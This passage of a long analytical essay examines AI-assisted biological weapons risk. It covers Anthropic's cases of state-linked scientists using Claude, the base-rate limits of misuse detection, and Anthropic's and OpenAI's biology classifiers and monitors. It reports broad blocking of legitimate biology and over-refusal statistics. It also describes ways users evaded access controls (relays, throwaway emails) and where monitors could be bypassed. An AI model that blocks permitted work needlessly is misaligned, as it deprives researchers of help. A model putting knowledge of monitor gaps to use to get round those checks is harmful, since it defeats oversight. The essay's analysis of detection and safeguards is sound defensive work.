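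If a modern programme worked in the same way, a scientist could describe their research to Claude truthfully and still be contributing to a weapon. Investigators might not discover this even if they read every message and interviewed the scientist, because only the people in charge would know what the research was for.

The Social Research Center's employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for either, but its operators revealed who it was in the reports they wrote with ChatGPT. The leaders of a secret weapons programme might never use the AI service their scientists use.

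The Biopreparat comparison shows that a weapons programme can employ scientists who mean no harm, but it doesn't make it more likely that any of these five worked for one. A state laboratory developing vaccines would also employ researchers who sincerely described their work as peaceful, and their conversations with Claude could look the same.

### What the experts made of it

Anthropic believes its cases show that state actors of concern are involved in significant dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls, often knowing that the research is dual use. It says the cases aren't evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude, and it says of the scientists in them, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

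Andrew Weber oversaw US nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes as an assistant secretary of defense under President Obama. He reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Volz. Weber's description assumes that the work was for weapons, which Anthropic has not concluded. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research was "meant to be weaponised", although he found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

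Weber also argued that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, so AI companies should deny their researchers access to such capable models. This argument applies whatever the five scientists intended, because if a country has a secret weapons programme, help given to its civilian scientists might eventually reach it. But the argument would justify excluding every biologist in those countries, and it doesn't help companies recognise the few who work on weapons.

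Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also reviewed the report before its release. According to Volz, she saw real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors are covertly using AI to improve their chances of creating dangerous pathogens. She warned that they could use seemingly legitimate research to "hide in plain sight".

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He told Gounder that nobody could determine from Anthropic's account whether the research had any relationship to a state weapons programme, and that it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret one. He gave three reasons:

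- **The subjects are ordinary.** The pathogens already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so scientists have good reason to study them.
- **Armed forces have legitimate interests in disease.** The US military, for example, pays for research on infections that could affect its troops.
- **Evading access controls has an innocent explanation.** It can point to secret weapons work, but scientists may also just want the best tools available for their research and careers.

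An expert in AI and biosecurity, who asked Gounder not to publish their name, made a similar point about access.

Koblentz's point about ordinary subjects is strongest for chikungunya and bird flu. It applies less directly to the two toxin cases, where most of the work didn't involve a circulating pathogen. Chikungunya's natural circulation gives scientists a good reason to study it, but it's also why Anthropic thinks an attack with the virus would be hard to recognise.

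Koblentz would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, who funds the work, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. An AI company may see some of this if a user uploads it, but governments are in a much better position to find the rest. Anthropic shared its chikungunya findings with government authorities, who may be able to investigate what the institute was doing. Anthropic hasn't reported any conclusion from those authorities.

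The published evidence supports Koblentz's caution better than Weber's description. Weber could still be right, because a secret programme would try to produce this kind of ambiguous record. But the report doesn't provide a way to tell such a programme apart from ordinary research in a blocked country.

### What the press reported

Several news outlets also made stronger claims than Anthropic did. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes five cases of models "being used to develop biological weapons". Zimmermann's (2026) headline, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, makes much the same claim. But according to the NBC News passage in Common Dreams, Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use Claude for nefarious purposes.

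Gounder's retelling differs from Anthropic's account in some details. She writes that the bird flu researcher was trying to make the virus spread better between people, whereas Anthropic describes a study of how the virus adapts to mammals. She also says the orthopoxvirus project aimed to make the viruses better at evading the immune system. Anthropic describes a project focused on weakening them and is concerned that the results could also be used to do the opposite.

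Claude had already given substantial help in some of the cases before Anthropic closed the accounts. Headlines that say Anthropic "blocked" the work, like those on the New York Times and CNN stories, can therefore also mislead.

When the report came out, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety concerns two days earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The company therefore had an interest in appearing vigilant. But it also took a risk by admitting that its model helped with research it considers potentially dangerous, so the timing alone is a poor reason to dismiss the cases.

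Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching the attempts and publishing them. But he wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Gounder that these efforts were voluntary. No US policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks to national security.

### Other companies and other users

Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Other companies may have found similar cases without publishing them. At least some of them know about the chikungunya platform, because Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies. The company whose model received the refused requests may also have records showing what happened next.

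The ChatGPT users in the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting asked outright about poisons or biological weapons. By Anthropic's reasoning, most of them were probably not sophisticated, and many may not have intended to hurt anyone. The five scientists on Claude, by contrast, had training and institutional backing and never mentioned a weapon.

All five cases therefore involve people who could already do advanced biology. At least four of the projects had some link to a state, through a military institute, a state-associated laboratory or a public research programme. An AI model might speed up work these users could do anyway. A novice might gain much more from the same model but would probably have no laboratory and little practical skill.

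Anthropic's five cases don't show how many novices or lone attackers are using AI models, or how dangerous those people are. Anthropic selected the cases as illustrations, so the absence of a lone attacker among them is not evidence that there are none. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat of bioterrorism, especially from people acting alone.

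The cases also provide little guidance on how to find a lone attacker. Much of the suspicious behaviour came from scientists trying to use Claude where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Someone acting alone in a supported country could open an account under their own name, from home, without mentioning an institution. Anthropic would then have little evidence except their questions.

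## Why does rarity make detection unreliable?

An AI company that has little evidence about a person beyond their questions needs a detector that judges those questions well. But even with an excellent detector, most alarms about biological weapons work would be false, because almost everyone it checks is harmless.

### One detector, two base rates

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far to trust an alarm. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Of all accounts, a share b × r is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f is harmless and flagged. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the precision:

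precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, of which 20,000 produce propaganda and 10 are used to develop biological weapons. For each problem it has a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the later examples that build on them.)

| | Propaganda | Weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful accounts | 20,000 | 10 |
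| Base rate | 0.02% | 0.00001% |
| Harmful accounts flagged | 18,000 | 9 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 99,980 | About 100,000 |
| Precision | About 15% | About 0.009% |

The two detectors are equally good, but only about one in 11,000 weapons alarms is correct. Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all ten weapons accounts would still have a precision of only 0.01%. Half of the weapons alarms would be correct only if the number of false alarms fell from 100,000 to nine, which requires a false-positive rate of about 9 in 100 million. The propaganda detector would reach the same precision with a false-positive rate of about 18 in 100,000, a little over a sixth of its current rate.

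Even an error rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, quote a letter in which a committee of computer scientists told the US Congress that a proposed system for spotting terrorists could not achieve such a low rate in practice. The committee also warned that monthly screening could wrongly flag as many as 3 million Americans a year. Jensen and his co-authors think this figure could be up to ten times too high, because a detector would tend to make the same mistakes every month. Similarly, a detector on an AI service might repeatedly flag the same few biologists.

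### What a large operation gives away

Suppose an influence operation has 50 accounts, and each independently has a 5% chance of being exposed. The chance that all 50 stay hidden is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The company therefore has about a 92% chance of exposing at least one account, and account linking may lead it to the rest. A person with a single account would have only a 5% chance of being exposed.

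This means the company can use a much stricter detector against propaganda. Suppose it raises the threshold for an alarm until recall drops to 5% and the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000. If the 20,000 propaganda accounts belong to 400 operations of 50 accounts each, the detector would flag about 1,000 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless accounts. About half the alarms would be correct, and the company would have at least one flagged account from which to investigate about 370 of the 400 operations. With the same settings, a search for ten unconnected weapons accounts would also produce about 1,000 false alarms, and would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

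Accounts in a real operation aren't fully independent, because the operator's habits affect all of them. Suppose half the operators are careful, with a 1% chance of exposure per account, and half are careless, with a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance of exposing a 50-account operation falls from 92% to about 69%.

A company also has more than one chance to detect a lone user, since a weapons project may involve dozens of questions. If each of 50 questions had an independent 5% chance of exposing the user, the chance of at least one doing so would again be 92%. But the questions all come from one person with one cover story, so a classifier that misses the first is likely to miss many of the others. False alarms also add up, so a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless questions will flag about 5% of harmless users who ask 50 questions at least once.

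### How signals combine

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal points to harm. It is the probability of seeing the signal in a harmful account divided by the probability of seeing it in a harmless one. An alarm from the invented detector has a likelihood ratio of 90% divided by 0.1%, or 900.

Bayes' rule is simpler when written with odds. The odds of harm after a signal are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Before any alarm, the odds that an account produces propaganda are about 1 to 5,000. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 900 raises them to 900 to 5,000, which is the same 15% probability as before. For weapons work, the same alarm raises the odds from 1 to 10 million to about 1 to 11,000.

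If several signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three signals with a ratio of 20 each have a combined ratio of 8,000. An account that showed all three would be about 62% likely to be producing propaganda, but only 0.08% likely to be doing weapons work. With six such signals, the combined ratio is 64 million and the probability of weapons work rises to about 86%. In principle, a company can therefore overcome extreme rarity with a few moderately good signals.

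It is hard to find six independent signals. A scientist might need a hidden location, a throwaway email address and a reseller relay just to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, so all three together may provide little more evidence than one of them. If honest scientists evade the restrictions as often as weapons scientists do, the signals have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't help distinguish the two groups.

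A single signal can be enough to identify an influence operation. For example, the six "Fish Food" tweets that came from one prompt had a very high likelihood ratio. The content of a biology request usually has a much lower ratio, since honest researchers ask many of the same things.

### Warnings from computer security and counterterrorism

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000, which is 200 times the rate of weapons accounts in the invented example.

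Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate but a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% of alarms would be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that such software is limited by its ability to avoid false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions.

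He also considered the people who have to respond to the alarms. Research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false, although nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Checking the 100,000 weapons alarms at ten minutes each would keep eight or nine people busy for a year. A large company could afford that, but each reviewer would have to recognise about one real case a year among some 11,000 false alarms.

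Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, made a similar case against searching large collections of personal data for patterns that might predict who would become a terrorist. Models of credit card fraud learn from thousands of known cases a year, but terrorist attacks are so rare and so different from one another that there are no useful patterns to learn. (The lack of examples also makes a detector hard to test.) False alarms would use up investigators' time and threaten the civil liberties of innocent people.

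Jonas and Harper's main example is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, made shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Asher searched for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion, and ended up with 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. They stress that more than 99% of the names were wrong.

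Five in 1,200 is still a remarkable result for such a rare event. There were 19 hijackers in a population of nearly 300 million, so a person on the list was about 66,000 times as likely to be one as a person chosen at random. Investigators could also have checked all 1,200 people. The more serious problem, which Jonas and Harper also raise, is that Asher made the list after the attack, when the hijackers and their methods were known. His success doesn't show that he would have picked the right characteristics a month earlier.

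Low precision doesn't always make a detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms defeats the purpose of having a detector. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Learning to Live With False Alarms*, compared detectors with the simple policy of treating every case alike. If the data are noisy, then as the event becomes rarer, even the best possible detector ends up only slightly better than that policy. If a missed case would be very harmful, users have to put up with many false alarms.

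### Screening in stages

Taipale (2007) answered Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. He accepted that a single test for a rare event produces mostly false alarms, but argued that real systems screen in stages, with a quick check of everyone followed by more accurate and more intrusive checks of those who remain. *Multi-Stage Classification* (Senator, 2005) explains that each stage improves accuracy but requires more data or more processing.

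Suppose the company adds two more stages to its invented detector, each of which keeps 90% of the harmful accounts and 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Propaganda: harmful / harmless | Precision | Weapons work: harmful / harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 18,000 / 99,980 | 15% | 9 / 100,000 | 0.009% |
| After stage 2 | 16,200 / 1,000 | 94% | 8.1 / 1,000 | 0.8% |
| After stage 3 | 14,580 / 10 | 99.9% | 7.3 / 10 | 42% |

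Three stages almost solve the problem only if their errors are independent. But the harmless accounts still flagged after two stages are the ones whose activity looks most like weapons work, such as those of virologists who study dangerous pathogens, so the third stage is likely to flag them too. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, about 200 harmless accounts would remain, and precision would be 3.5%.

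Taipale also pointed out that investigators can follow links from confirmed suspects to people whom an earlier stage had wrongly cleared. Jensen and colleagues simulated a related idea with 1,000 groups of five people. Each group had a 2% chance of consisting of terrorists, and each person received a suspicion score that contained random errors. A second round replaced each person's score with the average of their own score and their contacts' scores. This made the results much more accurate because the errors partly cancelled out.

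With the simulation's settings, a detector that assessed each person separately would have a recall of about 6% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Averaging would raise recall to about 60% if each person were linked only to the other four members of their group. The gain in the simulation was smaller because about half of the links went to people outside the group.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers almost no advantage against a terrorist who has no contact with others. It also works poorly if the detector makes the same mistake about everyone in a group. For example, averaging wouldn't clear a team of innocent virologists if the detector flagged them all for the same reason.

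### Starting from a lead

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start with known suspects. By late August 2001, US authorities had connected two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, to al-Qaeda and knew they might be in the country. Both had used their real names to get driving licences, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. Some of the hijackers also shared addresses, phone numbers, a credit card and a frequent flyer number, so finding one could have led to others.

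A lead changes the odds before the detector is used. Suppose the company learns from a reliable tip that one of 200 accounts is being used for weapons work. The odds that any given one of them is the weapons account are then 1 to 199, and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 900 raises them to about 4.5 to 1, or 82%. When the same detector searched all 100 million accounts, it raised about 11,000 false alarms for every correct one.

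However, the tip does not help find the other nine weapons accounts unless they are connected to the first. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008) reached a similar conclusion about terrorism. It said data analysis was certain to be very useful when investigators already have a person or event to start from. If they have neither a starting point nor labelled examples to learn from, it said, searching for patterns would probably bring minimal benefit.

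One lead can expose a whole influence operation. In biology, the chikungunya case also led Anthropic to dozens of other scientists. These scientists got access to Claude in the same way but did not necessarily share a purpose.

### Narrowing the population

A company can also raise precision by searching only where harmful accounts are more common. Taipale calls the increase in frequency relative to the general population "lift". Suppose 1 million of the company's accounts are used for serious biology, including all ten weapons accounts. Searching only these accounts gives a lift of 100. If the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, false alarms fall from 100,000 to about 1,000, and precision rises from 0.009% to about 0.9%.

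But the false-positive rate probably won't stay the same. It was low across all 100 million accounts partly because most people never ask about viruses. If biologists caused half of the original 100,000 false alarms, the rate among them is 5%, and precision in the smaller group is 0.018%. Removing 99% of the accounts only doubled precision, because the company narrowed the search using much the same information as the detector uses.

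The example of the 200 accounts has the same weakness. If they all belonged to virologists and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 18 instead of 900, and the probability of weapons work would be about 8% instead of 82%.

Narrowing the search is more useful when it uses different information, such as where a user works. Anthropic's 30-day review of state institutions left few enough research efforts for people to examine each one. But its precision is unknown, and a search by institution would miss a novice working alone.

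Jonas and Harper partly accept this approach. They say false alarms will make the results essentially useless unless investigators can first narrow the search to data known to contain a lot of real terrorist information. Taipale also cites a blog post in which Jonas called data mining useful for deciding which of several hundred thousand people with expired visas to investigate first. The two sides disagree more about how often investigators can find a suitable smaller group than about the arithmetic.

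### When the experts are the outliers

Without examples of weapons work to learn from, a company might look for anything unusual. Axelsson calls this anomaly detection, while signature detection looks for known kinds of bad behaviour. Anomaly detection can in principle find new methods of attack. But in the tests he reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than his imagined network could tolerate. Some signature detectors came close to what he required, though the ones tested on unfamiliar attacks caught far fewer of them. These results are more than 25 years old and are weak evidence of how accurate current tools are.

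A more lasting problem is that harmless people often do unusual things. As the National Research Council explains, the more characteristics a search considers together, the more likely any given person is to stand out. If a company looks at 50 independent characteristics, each of which is unusual in 5% of people, about 92% of people will be unusual in at least one way. The calculation is the same as for the 50-account operation, but here it makes the investigator's job harder.

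Searching for coordination avoids some of this trouble because it means looking for accounts that are too similar to one another. An eccentric person may differ from everyone else on a platform but is unlikely to post the same obscure links as 50 strangers.

Legitimate biologists are especially likely to stand out. A scientist who studies dangerous viruses uses terms few other people know and may upload data that only a few laboratories could produce. Suppose 10,000 such specialists use the service, and an anomaly detector ranks them and the ten weapons accounts above everyone else. If the company flagged all of these accounts, its precision would be only 0.1%, even though it had flagged no ordinary users.

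The company could compare specialists only with each other, but original research is supposed to differ from what other scientists are doing. It could instead compare each scientist with their own past behaviour, but then it would flag people who had just started a new project or changed jobs.

A weapons scientist could try to look ordinary. Jonas and Harper warn that searching for anomalies might be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could defeat it by acting as normally as possible.

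## Can the content of a request show whether biology research is meant to do harm?

Weapons work is hard to detect partly because it is rare, but it would still be hard to detect if it were common. Even if half of all requests about dangerous viruses came from people who wanted to build a weapon, a detector that judges only the text would have to treat identical requests alike. If a weapons scientist and a vaccine scientist ask for help with the same experiment in the same words, the detector can only flag both or neither.

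### The cost of overlap

Suppose a company receives 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones. Sixty of the harmful requests each have an exact double among the legitimate ones, and the other 40 are unlike anything a legitimate researcher would send. The company can catch those 40 without flagging any researchers. To catch 90, it must also flag 50 of the harmful requests that have doubles, along with the 50 legitimate requests that match them. A recall of 90% therefore means a false-positive rate of at least 50%.

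The general rule uses total variation distance, a measure of how much two groups differ. To calculate it, take every text that is more common among harmful requests than among legitimate ones, subtract its share of the legitimate requests from its share of the harmful ones, and add up the differences. The distance is 0 if both groups send exactly the same mix of texts and 1 if they have no texts in common. In the example it is 0.4. For any detector:

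recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

A detector can be treated as a list of texts to flag. Adding a text to the list raises recall by that text's share of harmful requests and raises the false-positive rate by its share of legitimate ones. The gap between the two rates is therefore widest when the list contains exactly the texts that are more common among harmful requests than among legitimate ones. This maximum gap equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of texts.

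The limit on how well a request's content can reveal intent applies to human experts as well as classifiers, and it is the same whether harmful requests are common or rare. Better training can bring a detector closer to this limit, but raising it takes new information, such as the user's employer or earlier conversations.

The false positives may fall mostly on a small group. Suppose only 10 of the 100 legitimate requests are about virology, and the 60 disguised harmful requests are all copies of those ten, six of each. To catch 90 harmful requests, a classifier must flag nine of the ten virology requests. The overall false-positive rate is 9%, but for virologists it is 90%. A classifier can therefore have a low average error rate and still wrongly flag most requests from scientists who work on dangerous subjects.

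### Why propaganda requests give more away

An operator who wants a model to pose as an ordinary voter has to describe the voter. The deception depends partly on how the text is written, so operators often include instructions for it in the request. Two operations made requests that few honest users would need to make. In the Russian campaign that promoted the International Burke Institute, users told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues to their origin. The builder of the Malaysian election platform asked for a dashboard that set the number of artificial views.

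Propaganda requests overlap with legitimate ones too. Novelists invent people, and advertising agencies write in the voice of their clients. A request for one post supporting a party looks the same whether it comes from a sincere supporter or a paid operator. But an operator who asks only for ordinary posts still has to publish them through fake accounts, which investigators can check for signs of coordination.

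A weapons scientist, by contrast, can ask for help with an experiment without lying to the model, because the harm comes from what someone later does with the results.

### What a biology request can reveal

Some biology requests are incriminating in themselves. In the system card for GPT-5, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, OpenAI divides sensitive biology into three categories:

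| Category | What it covers | What OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as making an attack more effective | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Help that would make it meaningfully easier to create, modify, grow or deploy a biological agent that can replicate itself | Give no detailed, practical help |
| Low-risk dual use | General scientific explanations | Explain at a high level |

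The text of a request can often show that it belongs to the weaponisation category. Intent is harder to judge for high-risk dual-use requests because, as OpenAI acknowledges, this category includes work on vaccines and medicines. A classifier may correctly place a request in this category without providing evidence of what the user wants to do with the answer.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of medical work that involves dangerous material. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

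A list of forbidden organisms wouldn't solve the problem. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that such lists adapt poorly to new technology and can create a false sense of security. With modern biotechnology, scientists can also use parts of one organism to give another new traits, so an organism's name may be a poor guide to the danger. Pannu and colleagues note that experts have for years preferred to judge research by what it is intended to do, such as make a pathogen more transmissible.

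"Intention" here means the goal of an experiment, which a request often states, and not the scientist's reason for pursuing it. The stated goal of the chikungunya grant application was to study how the virus could gain new properties, so a rule about experimental goals would have caught it. The same rule would catch a scientist who proposed the experiment to prepare a vaccine. That may be the right result if the experiment is dangerous whoever does it, but the rule doesn't identify people who mean harm.

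### The Claude Fable 5 classifier

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a model less capable in biology, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users. It says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

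The classifier learns from a set of rules about which content to restrict, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to spell out which harmless uses are exempt, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

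Anthropic released the new version in August 2026. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now have far less trouble asking about symptoms, laboratory results or biology coursework, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

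The 85% figure describes a change in the number of blocks, so it can't be converted into a false-positive rate. It does suggest that at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests Anthropic now considers acceptable, provided the new classifier doesn't miss dangerous requests that the old one caught. Anthropic didn't publish the recall of either version.

The improvement came from requests that a better classifier can tell apart, such as a patient's question about a blood test and a virologist's question about an experiment. Anthropic still blocks both well-meaning and dangerous virologists, and didn't try to tell them apart by their requests. As a safety margin, it also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary.

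Users may also still get help after a fallback. Opus 5, which now receives Fable 5's blocked requests, drafted the entire orthopoxvirus grant application.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

The first stage of OpenAI's monitor is a fast topical classifier that picks out biology. The second is a slower reasoning monitor, which assigns each answer to a category of the threat taxonomy and decides whether the user may see it. The GPT-5 system card gives these test results:

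| Part of the monitor | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate weaponisation and high-risk dual use from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI favoured recall and accepted that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses. It tested the reasoning monitor on difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline dual-use cases, so the monitor may do better on ordinary traffic. But the system catches a dangerous answer only if both stages flag it. If the errors were independent and the two recall figures applied to the same answers, it would catch about 80% of dangerous answers.

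The false-positive rate depends on what share of the test examples were dangerous, which the system card doesn't report. The rate would be about 46% if half were dangerous and about 15% if a quarter were.

These tests also define "precision" more narrowly than the rest of this discussion does, because OpenAI counted a flag as correct if the content was restricted. Flagging a vaccine researcher who asked for restricted help would therefore count as correct, even though the researcher meant no harm. The share of flagged users with a harmful purpose could be far lower than 64.7%.

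OpenAI isn't very worried about a single dangerous answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps. If each dangerous answer had an independent 16.2% chance of escaping the monitor, the chance of five in a row escaping would be about 1 in 9,000. But a user who finds one way past the monitor may be able to use it again. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI release with the same monitor, calls this the weakest assumption in OpenAI's case. It describes the combination of model training and monitoring as "moderately robust" and predicts that sophisticated users will have more success.

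In its July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported an early recall of 93.5% for its safeguards. The test used key prompts from red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) attempting six new tasks related to novel biological threats. These prompts differ from the earlier test examples, so the higher number doesn't show that the monitor improved.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a newer version of the monitor. It still has two stages, but the topical stage now also uses activation classifiers, which look for patterns in the model's internal computations. In higher-risk uses, these classifiers can pause an answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. The monitor also blocks some practical help with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, unless the user belongs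 to a vetted organisation.

Activation classifiers may detect danger that a simpler classifier would miss. But the model computes its activations from the conversation, so they can't add information about the user's purpose that isn't already there. OpenAI uses other information when it applies a stricter version of Astra's refusal training to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

### What the benchmarks measure

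OpenAI also tests how its models respond to biology requests without the monitor. The results below come from the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Safe response to severe requests | Safe response to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
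| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much less likely than GPT-5.4 to refuse harmless requests, but also slightly less safe. Astra was safer than Sol and refused only about 1% more of the harmless requests. It also did better than GPT-5.4 in all three columns, so the text of a request must allow better judgments than GPT-5.4 made.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found a similar change with its own test, BioTIER. According to OpenAI, Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra's refusal rates for the two groups differ by 78 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the groups is at least 0.78. This makes the two groups in BioTIER much easier to tell apart than those in the invented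 example, where the distance was 0.4.

But SecureBio sorted the requests by whether a model should answer them, not by whether the people behind them meant harm. A high score shows that a system can recognise restricted content. Testing whether it can recognise a harmful purpose would require similar requests from people whose purposes were known.

Restricted content can also be hard to recognise, especially when it isn't ordinary language. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins. They used specialised software to estimate whether each result was a plausible protein and likely to be toxic. The share of requests that produced a result meeting both criteria ranged from 0% to 50.7%. These are computer predictions, and nobody made the proteins to test them.

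A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to this risk. Two models had almost the same share of worrying results, about 24%, although one refused 42% of the requests and the other refused none. Some models that rarely refused produced little of concern because they weren't good enough at biology. The best of the language models used to judge the answers caught only 17.5% of the results that the specialised software had flagged.

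Quan and colleagues also trained a small classifier on biomedical text to check requests instead of answers. The classifier reduced the share of worrying results to 0.5% or less for every model, and they report that the models remained useful for harmless tasks. This is good evidence that specialised training helps a classifier recognise a dangerous subject. But the benchmark treats every request to design a toxin as an attack, whereas the scientists in Anthropic's toxin cases mostly gave medical reasons for such work.

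A smaller study gives weaker evidence of errors in the other direction. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) asked several models 73 harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly blocked three of them, about storing protein samples and growing bacteria. Richter also added hints of bad intent to 11 questions, and Gemini and Meta's model both missed a hint that someone wanted to add sugar in secret. One person wrote and scored the questions, so the study gives little evidence of how often such errors occur, but it shows that models can overlook intent even when the text contains a clue.

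### The dispute over broad blocking

In June 2026, before Anthropic revised the Fable 5 classifier, an anonymous biologist criticized its approach in a guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist complained that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and feared governments would make such restrictions mandatory. AI could save millions of lives by speeding up the discovery of new treatments, so blocking research could do great harm.

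The biologist also argued that the benefit is unproven, because all technology is dual use and Anthropic hasn't shown with data that access to current models makes mass murder easier than access to other technologies does. Outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims about biological risk. The biologist did examine BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark from Anthropic that outsiders can apply to see, and reported finding several errors within an hour. In one, a question about a human organ used data from mouse genes. The biologist hadn't checked every question and admitted that some of these criticisms might be mistaken.

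Errors in one benchmark are a good reason to want outside review of Anthropic's biosecurity tests, though they don't show that those tests are wrong. Anthropic's published evidence on uplift is also mixed, since the company found uplift in written plans but none in its small laboratory pilot.

The biologist also argues in the post that slow experiments limit progress in biology, so intelligence alone won't lead to sudden breakthroughs. If so, a model would give less help to someone developing a new weapon, but blocking it would also do less harm to medicine. The argument applies less to novices, who might use a model to learn what experts already know.

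The biologist adds that Chinese models would soon offer the same capabilities, so regulation would delay access by less than a year. Quan and colleagues' results give this some support because 20 of their 32 models refused fewer than 5% of the requests. Someone blocked by one company can therefore try another model, though it may be less capable.

Anthropic defended broad blocking when it announced the revised classifier. It said Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Because misuse could be catastrophic, Anthropic accepted many false positives while it improved the classifier. Anthropic and OpenAI say vetted researchers should get wider access.

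The August revision addressed many of the complaints about health and coursework, but not the one about professional research. Outsiders still could not inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claim of significant uplift.

Pannu and colleagues suggest a narrower approach, "a scalpel rather than an ax". They were writing about how to test AI models trained on biological data, but filtering a chatbot's users involves the same trade-off. They would give priority to capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. Toxins would be a lower priority because, although they can kill many people, they don't spread from person to person. A classifier built on this principle might allow much of the toxicology that Fable 5 still blocks.

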